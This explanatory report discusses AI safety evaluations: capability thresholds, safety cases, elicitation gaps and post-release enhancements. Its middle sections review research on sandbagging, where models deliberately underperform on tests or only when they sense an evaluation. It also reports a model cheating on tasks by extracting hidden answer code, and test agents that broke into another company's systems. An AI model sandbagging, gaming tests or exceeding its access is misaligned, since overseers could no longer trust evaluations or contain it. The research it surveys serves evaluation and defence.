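# Should AI safety evaluations target today's model or its likely successors?

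## What can a safety evaluation be aimed at?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause serious harm, or whether the protections around it hold. Developers run most of these tests themselves, usually shortly before a release, and some also give early access to government institutes or specialist firms. The results help developers decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which restrictions. Companies began to publish policies on these evaluations in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, counts twelve companies that had done so by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

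A test result describes one model on one date, but decisions based on it last for months or longer. During that time, customers build new software around the model and the developer updates it. A stronger successor is often already in training. Developers therefore have to choose whether to design a test to learn about the current model or a future one.

### The basic terms, with one example

OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities, in the second half of 2026 illustrates most of the vocabulary.

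A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do. This report is chiefly concerned with capabilities that could cause severe harm. In cybersecurity, the standard small test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the tester hides a random string in a computer system and the model has to break in and retrieve it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses this format because it is easy to score, since the model either retrieves the string or does not. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these exercises lack realism and represent defenders poorly, so the UK government's AI Security Institute moved on to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with realistic layouts and several operating systems.

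The AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range so far, Zero Energy, imitates a well-protected company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 of 12 successes for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with a fastest run of 5 hours 18 minutes at a cost of about $50. The testers had switched off the models' cyber protections. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The runs are good evidence of a jump in ability from one model to the next, but much weaker evidence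 about what a customer could do to a defended company.

Simulations of this kind are slow and expensive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, estimates in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that automated comparisons with earlier models take a few days and tests of particular bottleneck skills take up to a couple of weeks. It doubts that developers can run full threat simulations on every model.

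A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or a law calls for stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. A model at High needs protections before deployment, and one at Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

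On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had reached Critical. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra had. Ruling out a dangerous capability means showing by tests that a model lacks it, so failing to rule it out does not show that the model has it. OpenAI acted on the weaker August finding by tightening security and pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls.

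A *safeguard* is a measure that keeps a capable model from causing harm. Examples include refusals, monitoring, and protecting the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it up) from theft. *Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses. Much of it consists of writing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further layers, such as automated classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts, to catch the requests that Astra fails to refuse, about one in twelve on these tests.

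A *safety case* brings such results together. The standard definition, cited in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they decommission the system.

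Goemans and colleagues show what a safety case would look like for hacking. The developer starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and looks for the easiest route to harm, for example a non-expert who, with the model's help, finds flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a trained apprentice could. Capture-the-flag puzzles stand in for that work. The developer measures how non-experts and apprentices score on the puzzles unaided, and then has to show that the model does not raise non-experts to the apprentices' level. This is an inability argument, meaning that the system is considered safe because it could not do serious harm even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument based on a list of capability "red lines". OpenAI can no longer make this argument about Astra and hacking, so its case has to rest on the safeguards.

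### Four possible targets

"The model" in a sentence like "the model is safe" can refer to at least four things.

The narrowest target is the model as shipped, which is one version with the refusals, filters, tools and access rules that customers get. The 91.5% refusal rate applies to a target of this kind, or something close to it.

An evaluation can also target what today's weights will be able to do after outsiders improve them. Users add *scaffolding*, software that lets a model plan, use tools, keep notes and retry. Those with the necessary access also do *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller set of data. With better prompts, tools or training, the same weights can do more than the developer's test showed, and the difference is called the *elicitation gap*. OpenAI says in its framework, which METR excerpts, that it regards any one-time measurement as "a lower bound, rather than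 a ceiling". This target matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. A developer cannot take such a model offline once copies are in circulation, so Goemans and colleagues think its safety case may need more foresight.

A third target is the series of checkpoints (saved states of a model in training) and updates that a developer produces between full rounds of testing. Developers make many checkpoints and do not test each one thoroughly, so their policies have to specify how much change requires a new round. Google DeepMind reassesses later versions of a released model if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

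The last possible target is the next generation of models, which evaluators cannot test because nobody has trained it yet. They can only infer its abilities from those of present models.

The phrase "today's model" is ambiguous because developers have stronger models in house than the public has. In early August 2026, the public had GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High for cyber. Vetted security professionals were about to get a more permissive version of it (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). OpenAI's own staff had Astra, a more dangerous model than Sol. A customer and an OpenAI security engineer who each asked whether OpenAI's current model could break into hardened systems would have been asking about different models.

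A model can also cause harm while it is still inside the company that developed it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during the company's own cyber testing. No release decision would have prevented that. Internal use may even be the main concern for some capabilities, such as speeding up AI research, which has its most direct effect inside an AI laboratory. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement, and it is the first model at that level that the company has deployed externally. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI had been using the model internally.

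### Which decision needs which target

Different decisions depend on different targets, and they have to stay right for different lengths of time.

| Decision | What it depends on | How long it has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Release through a hosted service | The model as shipped, plus what users build around it | Until the developer restricts, updates or retires the model |
| Release of the weights | The weights after anyone's later improvements | Permanently |
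| Internal use | The newest checkpoints | From the first use in house until the next assessment |
| Further training | Checkpoints that do not exist yet | Until the next test during the run |
| Security spending | The most capable weights the developer will soon hold | From before those weights exist for as long as they are worth stealing |
| Law | Every later model within its scope | Years |

Developers usually reassess hosted models about every six months. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that METR excerpts, a model needs a full assessment when it is notably stronger on automated tests, by the equivalent of four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for more efficient algorithms), or when it has accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. Microsoft screens its models at least every six months. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose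 AI sets the same maximum interval for updating the report on a developer's most capable models. Under California law, large developers must provide summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

Capabilities can change a lot in six months at the present pace. OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High for cyber in February 2026, and by 7 August it could no longer rule out Critical for Astra. A developer that tested only every six months could have missed the whole move between the two levels. Most of these policies also require an earlier test when capability jumps, but this safeguard depends heavily on someone noticing the jump in time. Test designers also struggle to keep up. According to Constantin, Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the institute's chief executive said that he and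 his colleagues had expected it to last much longer.

Security decisions are the least able to wait for a finished model. The Frontier Model Forum observes that misuse by people with few resources generally becomes a serious concern only once a model is widely available, so a developer can deal with it close to release. But a capability that would be valuable to a sophisticated adversary is dangerous as soon as that adversary can steal the weights, which may be in the middle of training. There is little public evidence on how long the necessary security work takes, though OpenAI has given one example. After agents running one of its cyber evaluations compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks to harden its training infrastructure. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

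### Assumptions about existing and future models

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) distinguishes between present and future models more sharply than most work does. Barnett and Thiergart both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their paper is a conceptual analysis with no experiments. It describes two testing procedures that developers' safety plans tend to treat as one.

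For an existing model, evaluators work out how it could cause harm, design proxy tasks to stand in for the harmful ones, and try hard to get the model to perform the proxies. If it succeeds, they hold back release or further training. A reassuring result depends on three assumptions: that the evaluators have thought of all the routes to harm, that a model that fails the proxy task would also fail the real one, and that they have drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for human misuse, since evaluators can hope to understand what human attackers would try. They see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find routes that people have not considered.

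For a future model the procedure has an extra step. Evaluators look in present models for *precursor capabilities*, abilities that should appear before the dangerous one does, and the developer stops and adds protections when a precursor shows up. The list of assumptions grows to seven. Three of them carry over from the testing of existing models, with more uncertainty attached. The other four are new:

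- The precursor really is necessary, so that no model acquires the dangerous ability without it.
- The gap in training computing between precursor and danger is wide enough for a test to fall inside it.
- Evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including data quality and new algorithms as well as computing.
- Their forecasts are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart thought the tracking was feasible if developers reported honestly. They found no adequate justification for the rest, and pointed out that forecasters had no track record and might have few model generations in which to build one.

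The evidence from Astra bears most on the assumption about the gap, and it is mixed. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol solved nothing and GPT-6 Astra solved everything it finished, so a count of full solves would have given no warning. The results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing firm Irregular, look more gradual. Success on Irregular's hard challenges rose from 17% to 39% between the same two models, and neither model solved any in the top category. How abrupt a change looks depends partly on how finely the test is graded.

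Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and that development stop if the justification is inadequate. They would still run evaluations for the information they provide, but would not let developers cite them as proof of safety.

Testers, time and access are limited, so evaluators must decide which target to prioritize. One simple answer is to test today's model, because it is the only one anyone can measure, a second team can check the result, and the developer can test again when the model changes. The other is to test with its likely successors in mind, because safeguards and security take time to build, and by the time a dangerous capability appears in a finished model, the developer already holds the weights.

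## How far can a test fall short of what a model can already do?

Evaluators can trust a success much more than a failure. A model that breaks into a test network can do at least that, but one that fails may only have lacked the right prompts, tools or computing power. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore calls test results lower bounds on what a model can do, as OpenAI does in its framework. The paper cites GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common kind of memory bug) in one benchmark. When another team ran the same model with better scaffolding, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

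In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of tasks. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to give such answers. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself. For example, it can ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French-English dictionary. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because there may be a working prompt that nobody has found.

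Even the lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. The 11-hour estimate may well be too low, because a run in which the model cheats is weak evidence of whether it could have solved the task honestly.

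### Ordinary causes of a shortfall

Many failures have little to do with ability. METR (2024) called these spurious failures in its guidelines for testers. For example, the software around the model might cut off the task instructions, or the model might assume that a human will finish the job. METR advised testers to fix such problems and run the task again, or to count the run as a success. Other failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, count as real once testers have tried in good faith to remove them on a separate set of practice tasks. Tradeoffs, where a fix for one task causes trouble on another, fall in between. A model that checks every step, for example, may run out of budget before it finishes. METR described this scheme as informed guesswork and had not confirmed by experiment that the three categories hold up, but using it does require testers to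 explain each failure.

Developers have sometimes left basic techniques out of their tests. According to the blog post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in writing before it answers, or best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts. Anthropic still believed that its elicitation gap was small.

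Testers can also stop too early. The AI Security Institute (AISI) varied how many tokens, or chunks of text, a model could process on each of its narrower hacking tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved around 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. A flat score is harder to interpret. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that extra computing may not help on that task, or the test may give the model no way to use it.

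Safety training also lowers scores, because a model that declines a question about pathogens scores the same as one that does not know the answer. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends testing every model both with and without its safeguards. The paper found that Meta's cybersecurity tests "without guardrails" had used models that still refused some requests, and that outside evaluators mostly saw only the safeguarded version. Access has since improved in at least one case. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both a "railfree" version and the final one, and could read the model's raw reasoning.

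Early checkpoints can do poorly on tests because they lack later training. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may learn little from benchmarking an early-stage model before fine-tuning. A checkpoint that cannot yet follow instructions or use tools will fail a hacking task however much it knows about hacking. Under METR's guidelines, testers should first train the model in both skills and check that it is no worse at them than earlier generations. This extra work makes mid-training tests more expensive, and developers depend on those tests for early warnings.

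More time and better access would reduce all of these shortfalls. Outside evaluators currently have too little of either for rigorous testing, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS.

### Underperformance on purpose

Extra effort is less certain to help if the model is holding back. Researchers call deliberate underperformance in a test *sandbagging*. A developer could train a model to do it in order to fool auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. A developer could also cause it by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training meant to remove a dangerous ability may only suppress it, and that training a model not to refuse may leave it giving poor answers instead. A model might also underperform as a strategy of its own, for instance to avoid restrictions on its release.

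There is some evidence that current models have the skills to sandbag. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and show considerable situational awareness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to do so. There is less evidence that models choose to sandbag without being told to. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models underperformed without explicit instructions, but those were in controlled settings. METR runs automated monitors for sandbagging, which it had recently improved according to its *February 2026 progress report*.

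How far a test falls short also depends on its purpose. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a model that hides a dangerous ability from one that holds back on safety work, for example by reporting the obvious flaws in a piece of code but not the hard-to-find ones. Holding back on safety work may be harder to catch, because the reviewer usually has no correct answers to check against.

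IAPS points out that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning. If that reasoning doesn't reveal the sandbagging, evaluators need another way to elicit the hidden ability, and several teams have tested how well they can do this.

### Experiments with abilities that researchers hid

To measure an elicitation gap, researchers need a model whose real ability they already know. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by hiding the ability themselves. They trained capable models of about 7 billion parameters on good answers when the prompt contained a password, and on a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. The resulting *password-locked* models did well with the password and imitated the weaker model without it. The team then tried to recover the ability without the password, using the score with the password as the target.

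On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, fine-tuning on a single good sample answer often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 samples were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred samples, perhaps because a model learns less from a single letter than from a full solution. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password.

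Results were worse when the sample answers were poor. With answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama itself but often stayed far below their real level, however many samples the team used. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used sample answers from an earlier Claude. The team also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers and needs no sample answers. It recovered most of the coding ability but did worse in maths, because the locked model started out so weak that it produced few correct solutions to reward.

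These locks may also be easier to open than natural ones, because the team added them late in training. In a small-scale test, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods and used a second, tougher kind of lock called circuit-breaking, which diverts a model's internal activity away from the hidden ability every time the model runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in that study, both prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Activation steering, which adds fixed values to a model's internal activity, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

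Le and colleagues think steering failed because of how the lock works. They recorded a model's internal activity on the same questions when it answered honestly and when it held back, and took the average difference as a direction *v*, scaled to length 1. Ordinary steering pushes the activity *h* some distance along *v*. Le and colleagues instead set its position along *v* to the value *t* that it has when the model is honest, so that *h* becomes

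h − (h·v)v + tv

The middle term removes the current position along *v*, and the last term adds the honest one. In one small model, the locked state was at −28 and the honest state at +68. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way from the first to the second, then rose sharply, so a push that is too weak has almost no effect.

Across eleven password-locked models, this method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, as good as fine-tuning. On the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, it recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. It failed on circuit-broken models, where the diversion acts again later in the computation.

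Two to five pairs of honest and dishonest answers were enough to find the direction. But for the password-locked models, Le and colleagues got the honest answers by entering the password. Evaluators who suspect a lock do not have the password, so they would need to get honest answers another way. The directions were also almost unrelated between models told to underperform and models trained to, so a direction found for one kind of sandbagging does not restore performance in the other.

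Niyigaba and colleagues did not use the password. They found the attention heads (components that carry information between parts of a text) whose links to related heads weakened most when the model underperformed. They then switched those heads off or retrained only them. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of several methods on Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, in both base and instruction-trained versions.

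| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Retraining selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

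On both password-locked models, ordinary fine-tuning did much worse than putting five solved examples in the prompt. This differs from the earlier results, probably because Niyigaba and colleagues used few training examples, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions like these. No method did best on all four models, so evaluators who rely on a single method could badly underestimate a model.

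Luck also matters, because the same fine-tuning procedure could look like a success in one run and a failure in another. When Niyigaba and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to underperform on science questions and then fine-tuned it, accuracy averaged 77% over five runs, with a spread of 32 points either way.

### A blind test

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which models had a lock. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, instead ran a test in which a red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to work out which ones.

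The red team made both sandbaggers by training a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to imitate one with 8 billion. The first, Cedar, underperformed on almost everything. The second, Oak, underperformed only on capture-the-flag hacking tasks. Its "password" was a two-space indent in the list of available tools, which made it do well on those tasks, while the usual four-space indent made it do badly. The red team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as double negatives, to arouse false suspicion.

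In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal activity, but could not train the models. It judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and said Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. Prompting was particularly misleading, since some prompts raised the harmless models' scores more than Cedar's. Probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, did point to Cedar. But they also reacted to the double negatives, and the blue team did not rely on them.

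In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. It trained models on a single correct solution to a task from the test itself, which fully restored Cedar's performance. The team still got only two of the five models right, partly because it ran out of time before trying the method on hacking tasks. Taylor and colleagues later confirmed that the method would have worked on Oak too. Training on solutions to a different task helped with Cedar but not with Oak, and training the models not to refuse had no effect on either.

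Training on the single solution sometimes did more than remove the lock. It raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 for the password, and raised one harmless model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. This makes it a poor way to identify a sandbagger, but the extra gain matters less to evaluators who only want to know how dangerous a model could become if someone fine-tuned it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training routinely for now, but warn that a password lock may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals.

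### Do evaluators need an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that no test can establish an upper bound on what a model can do, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited its full capabilities. Learning from context makes this worse, because a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills from material it reads while doing the task.

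Evaluators need to know whether anyone likely to misuse the model could get dangerous help from it, not the absolute limit of what it can do. If they try harder than any such person could and still get no dangerous help, that is good evidence of safety, even though someone with unlimited resources might have succeeded. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* takes a similar view, and relates elicitation to the technical skill, subject knowledge and computing that different kinds of attacker have. In its guidelines, METR asks testers to declare that they do not expect another team to do much better, and suggests having a second team try. People can check that declaration more easily than a claim about the model's absolute limit, which they cannot test.

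Barnett and Thiergart accept this reply in principle for human misuse, but they doubt that current evaluations are good enough to support it. The evidence from the experiments is mixed.

Evaluators can have tools that customers lack, including a version of the model without refusals and the freedom to fine-tune it. In the blind test, training on one example succeeded where sixteen special prompts had failed. Le and colleagues cite Che and colleagues' argument that tampering with a model's internals in this way gives a more cautious estimate than prompting can. That is usually right, but the results for the password-locked Mistral models show that a badly chosen form of tampering can reveal less capability than a good prompt. Evaluators should try both and report the higher score.

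Customers, however, have more people and more time than evaluators. The blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models, whereas a popular model has very many users who can experiment for months. The evaluators' advantage also disappears if the weights leak or the developer publishes them, because attackers can then fine-tune too. As for states, Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that they might not bother to get the most out of a model that was no better than their own experts, but that this would change once models offered new abilities or cheap automation. States have much more reason to make that effort with a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity.

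Sandbagging is a bigger problem for the reply, which depends on the attacker having to work at least as hard as the evaluator to reach the same ability. That holds for a password lock, which withholds the ability from everyone without the password, but not for a model that underperforms only when it recognises a test. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to do this. It answered 85% of questions correctly in normal use and 4% when the prompt contained signs of an evaluation, so an ordinary user would get its full ability without any effort. Their method for recovering the hidden ability restored 99% of the difference, but it again relied on a comparison with the model's behaviour when those signs were absent.

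The reply also does not address a model acting on its own. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such a model might use abilities that no human tester had brought out. They add that fine-tuning cannot bring out abilities in areas where the model is better than people, because nobody can write the sample answers.

A 2026 experiment suggests that this last obstacle can sometimes be overcome. One team trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers up to 90% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*. A second team tried to restore its performance with help only from weaker models. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that fine-tuning on the weaker models' flawed answers broke the sandbagging, and reinforcement learning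 then brought back the full ability. Neither step worked reliably alone. Without the fine-tuning, reinforcement learning nearly always taught the model to earn the reward without doing the task properly. The tasks were maths, science and competitive programming. The researchers could check the answers afterwards and knew from the start how well the model could do, but evaluators of a new model with abilities beyond their own would have neither advantage.

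## How much do tools, scaffolding and extra computing add after release?

A customer can make a model much more capable without changing its weights, for example by giving it a new tool or paying for a longer run. Researchers call such improvements *post-training enhancements*, a term that also covers fine-tuning. Most enhancements other than fine-tuning need no access to the weights, so any customer can try them. A developer therefore has to consider how much other people will add to the model's capabilities, even if it got the best performance it could during testing.

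### How the same weights come to do more

On its own, a language model reads text and produces text. The simplest enhancement is to change the prompt. It can include a few solved examples, or ask the model to reason step by step so that it can use each written step to produce the next.

Tools supply abilities that the model lacks. Software scans the model's output for a command, such as a search query or a sum, runs it, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. Toolformer beat GPT-3, a model about 26 times its size, on questions about facts, maths and dates. It did not get noticeably better at translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

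Scaffolding repeats this cycle and keeps track of it. AutoGPT, an early example, had GPT-4 write a list of sub-tasks, rank them, store them in memory and carry them out. Reflexion, another early scaffold, shows the model the result of its last action, has it describe how it could have done better, and adds that description to the prompt for the next attempt.

Software can also collect many answers and submit only one. This can be the most common answer, a method called majority voting, or the one rated highest by a *verifier*, a model trained to recognise correct solutions.

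Longer reasoning uses the extra computing within a single attempt. The model tries an approach, checks it, and tries another if it fails. When the record of its work grows too long, the model writes a summary and continues from it.

Several copies of a model can also work together. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a scaffold called Triframe, in which one copy advises on strategy, several propose the next action, and others compare the proposals. The software then carries out the best-rated one.

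Connecting a model to tools can produce abilities that testing the model alone in a chat window could not measure. One team connected several copies of GPT-4 to the web and to a liquid-handling robot, and the resulting system planned and ran chemical syntheses.

### Converting gains into training computing

Ten extra points on a maths test may be a bigger or smaller improvement than ten on a coding test, so Davidson and colleagues express each enhancement's benefit as a *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more training computing would have given the same improvement. They measure how well a model trained with an amount of computing C performs with the enhancement, then estimate C′, the computing needed to train a model that performs as well without it. The gain is C′/C.

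One example from Davidson and colleagues is a verifier for school maths problems. Its developers had a model attempt 7,500 training problems, then fine-tuned a copy to predict which solutions were correct. For each new problem, the original model generated 100 solutions and the verifier chose one. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did better than a 175-billion-parameter model that had been fine-tuned on correct answers but had no verifier. Both models were trained on the same amount of text, so their training computing was proportional to their size, and Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at 26. Because the smaller model did better, the verifier improved performance by more than a 26-fold increase in training computing would have. Fine-tuning the verifier took about 0.05% of the computing used for the original training, but answering a question took about 200 times as much computing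 as before.

The table shows this result with four others from the same survey.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost per answer, as a multiple of the usual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Looking up similar text in a database | Over 43 on one text-prediction test, much lower on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
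| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on school maths | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Agent that searches a tree of possible actions (LATS) | Over 10 on short programming tasks | None | About 80 |

In its summary of the same title, Epoch AI, a research group that took part in the survey, puts the typical gain at 5 to 30 times. The one-time cost was always below about 10% of the original training cost and often below 0.1%.

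These figures are now mostly of historical interest because developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so current models have much of this gain at release. The figures were also uncertain because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on published results, whose authors had reason to choose tests that favored their methods. A high figure can also mean that extra training hardly helps on a particular test. For step-by-step reasoning, the large comparison model had been trained on too little text for its size, which inflated the estimate, and the gains were smaller when Davidson and colleagues used data from newer models.

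Multiplying the separate gains does not reliably give the total effect, because two enhancements may fix the same weakness. A verifier that catches arithmetic slips, for example, adds less once the model has a calculator. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but found few studies that measured enhancements both separately and together. A partial exception is Minerva, a model fine-tuned on scientific text and also tested with majority voting. Voting raised the estimated gain from 5 to 6 on a school maths test, from 5 to 12 on science questions, and from 1,700 to 1.2 million on competition maths. It therefore multiplied the gain by 1.2, 2.4 and about 700 respectively. Davidson and colleagues considered some of the highest estimates implausible.

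### An attempt at a forecast

People writing safety policies need to know how fast such gains build up after a model is released, especially if its weights are public or stolen. In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate this in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation.

They listed enhancements by date and adjusted each gain to an imagined average task. For instance, a web-browsing tool with a gain of 20 on question answering counted as 8 overall. To allow for overlap within a category, they raised the smaller gain to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying the gains together. Toolformer had a gain of 7 alone, but they gave it an exponent of 0.3 because it overlapped with earlier tools. It therefore raised the total for tools from 9 to 9 × 7^0.3, or about 16.

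They then combined the five categories (tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among answers, and better fine-tuning data) in order of size, from C₀ to C₄:

total = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

The categories are ranked from largest to smallest, and each exponent is 0.6 times the one before, so smaller categories count for less. By late 2023 the category totals were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. The formula combines these into a total of about 45,000, whereas plain multiplication would give about 860 million. The choice of exponents therefore matters far more than any single measurement. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6 because it seemed roughly right after they weighed arguments on both sides and tried a few combinations.

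The forecast's best-fit line rises about tenfold a year. At that pace, about seven months of enhancements alone would match a fourfold increase in training computing. The seven months and the fourfold increase are both close to the triggers for a new assessment in Anthropic's policy, but the forecast is too weak to support those triggers.

Lifland and colleagues described their work as unfinished and said that it contained many guesses they had not always justified and that the average task was poorly defined. They had wrongly guessed that the LATS agent would make an older scaffold, ReAct, redundant. On one question-answering test, the estimated gain was about 400 for LATS alone and 1,800 for the two together. They concluded that forecasters needed experiments on how enhancements combine, using tests relevant to dangerous capabilities.

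Applying the tenfold trend to a model released today would also count some improvements twice. The trend comes from methods that researchers published between 2020 and 2023, and current models already have many of those methods built in.

### What extra computing buys

Recent experiments avoid most of these problems by keeping the model fixed and changing only its computing budget. The strongest results are in cybersecurity. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Models released since November 2025 could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget, while older ones gained less.

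In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. An evaluator who tested only at 2 million tokens could therefore conclude that the model was far below a danger threshold that it could cross at 50 million.

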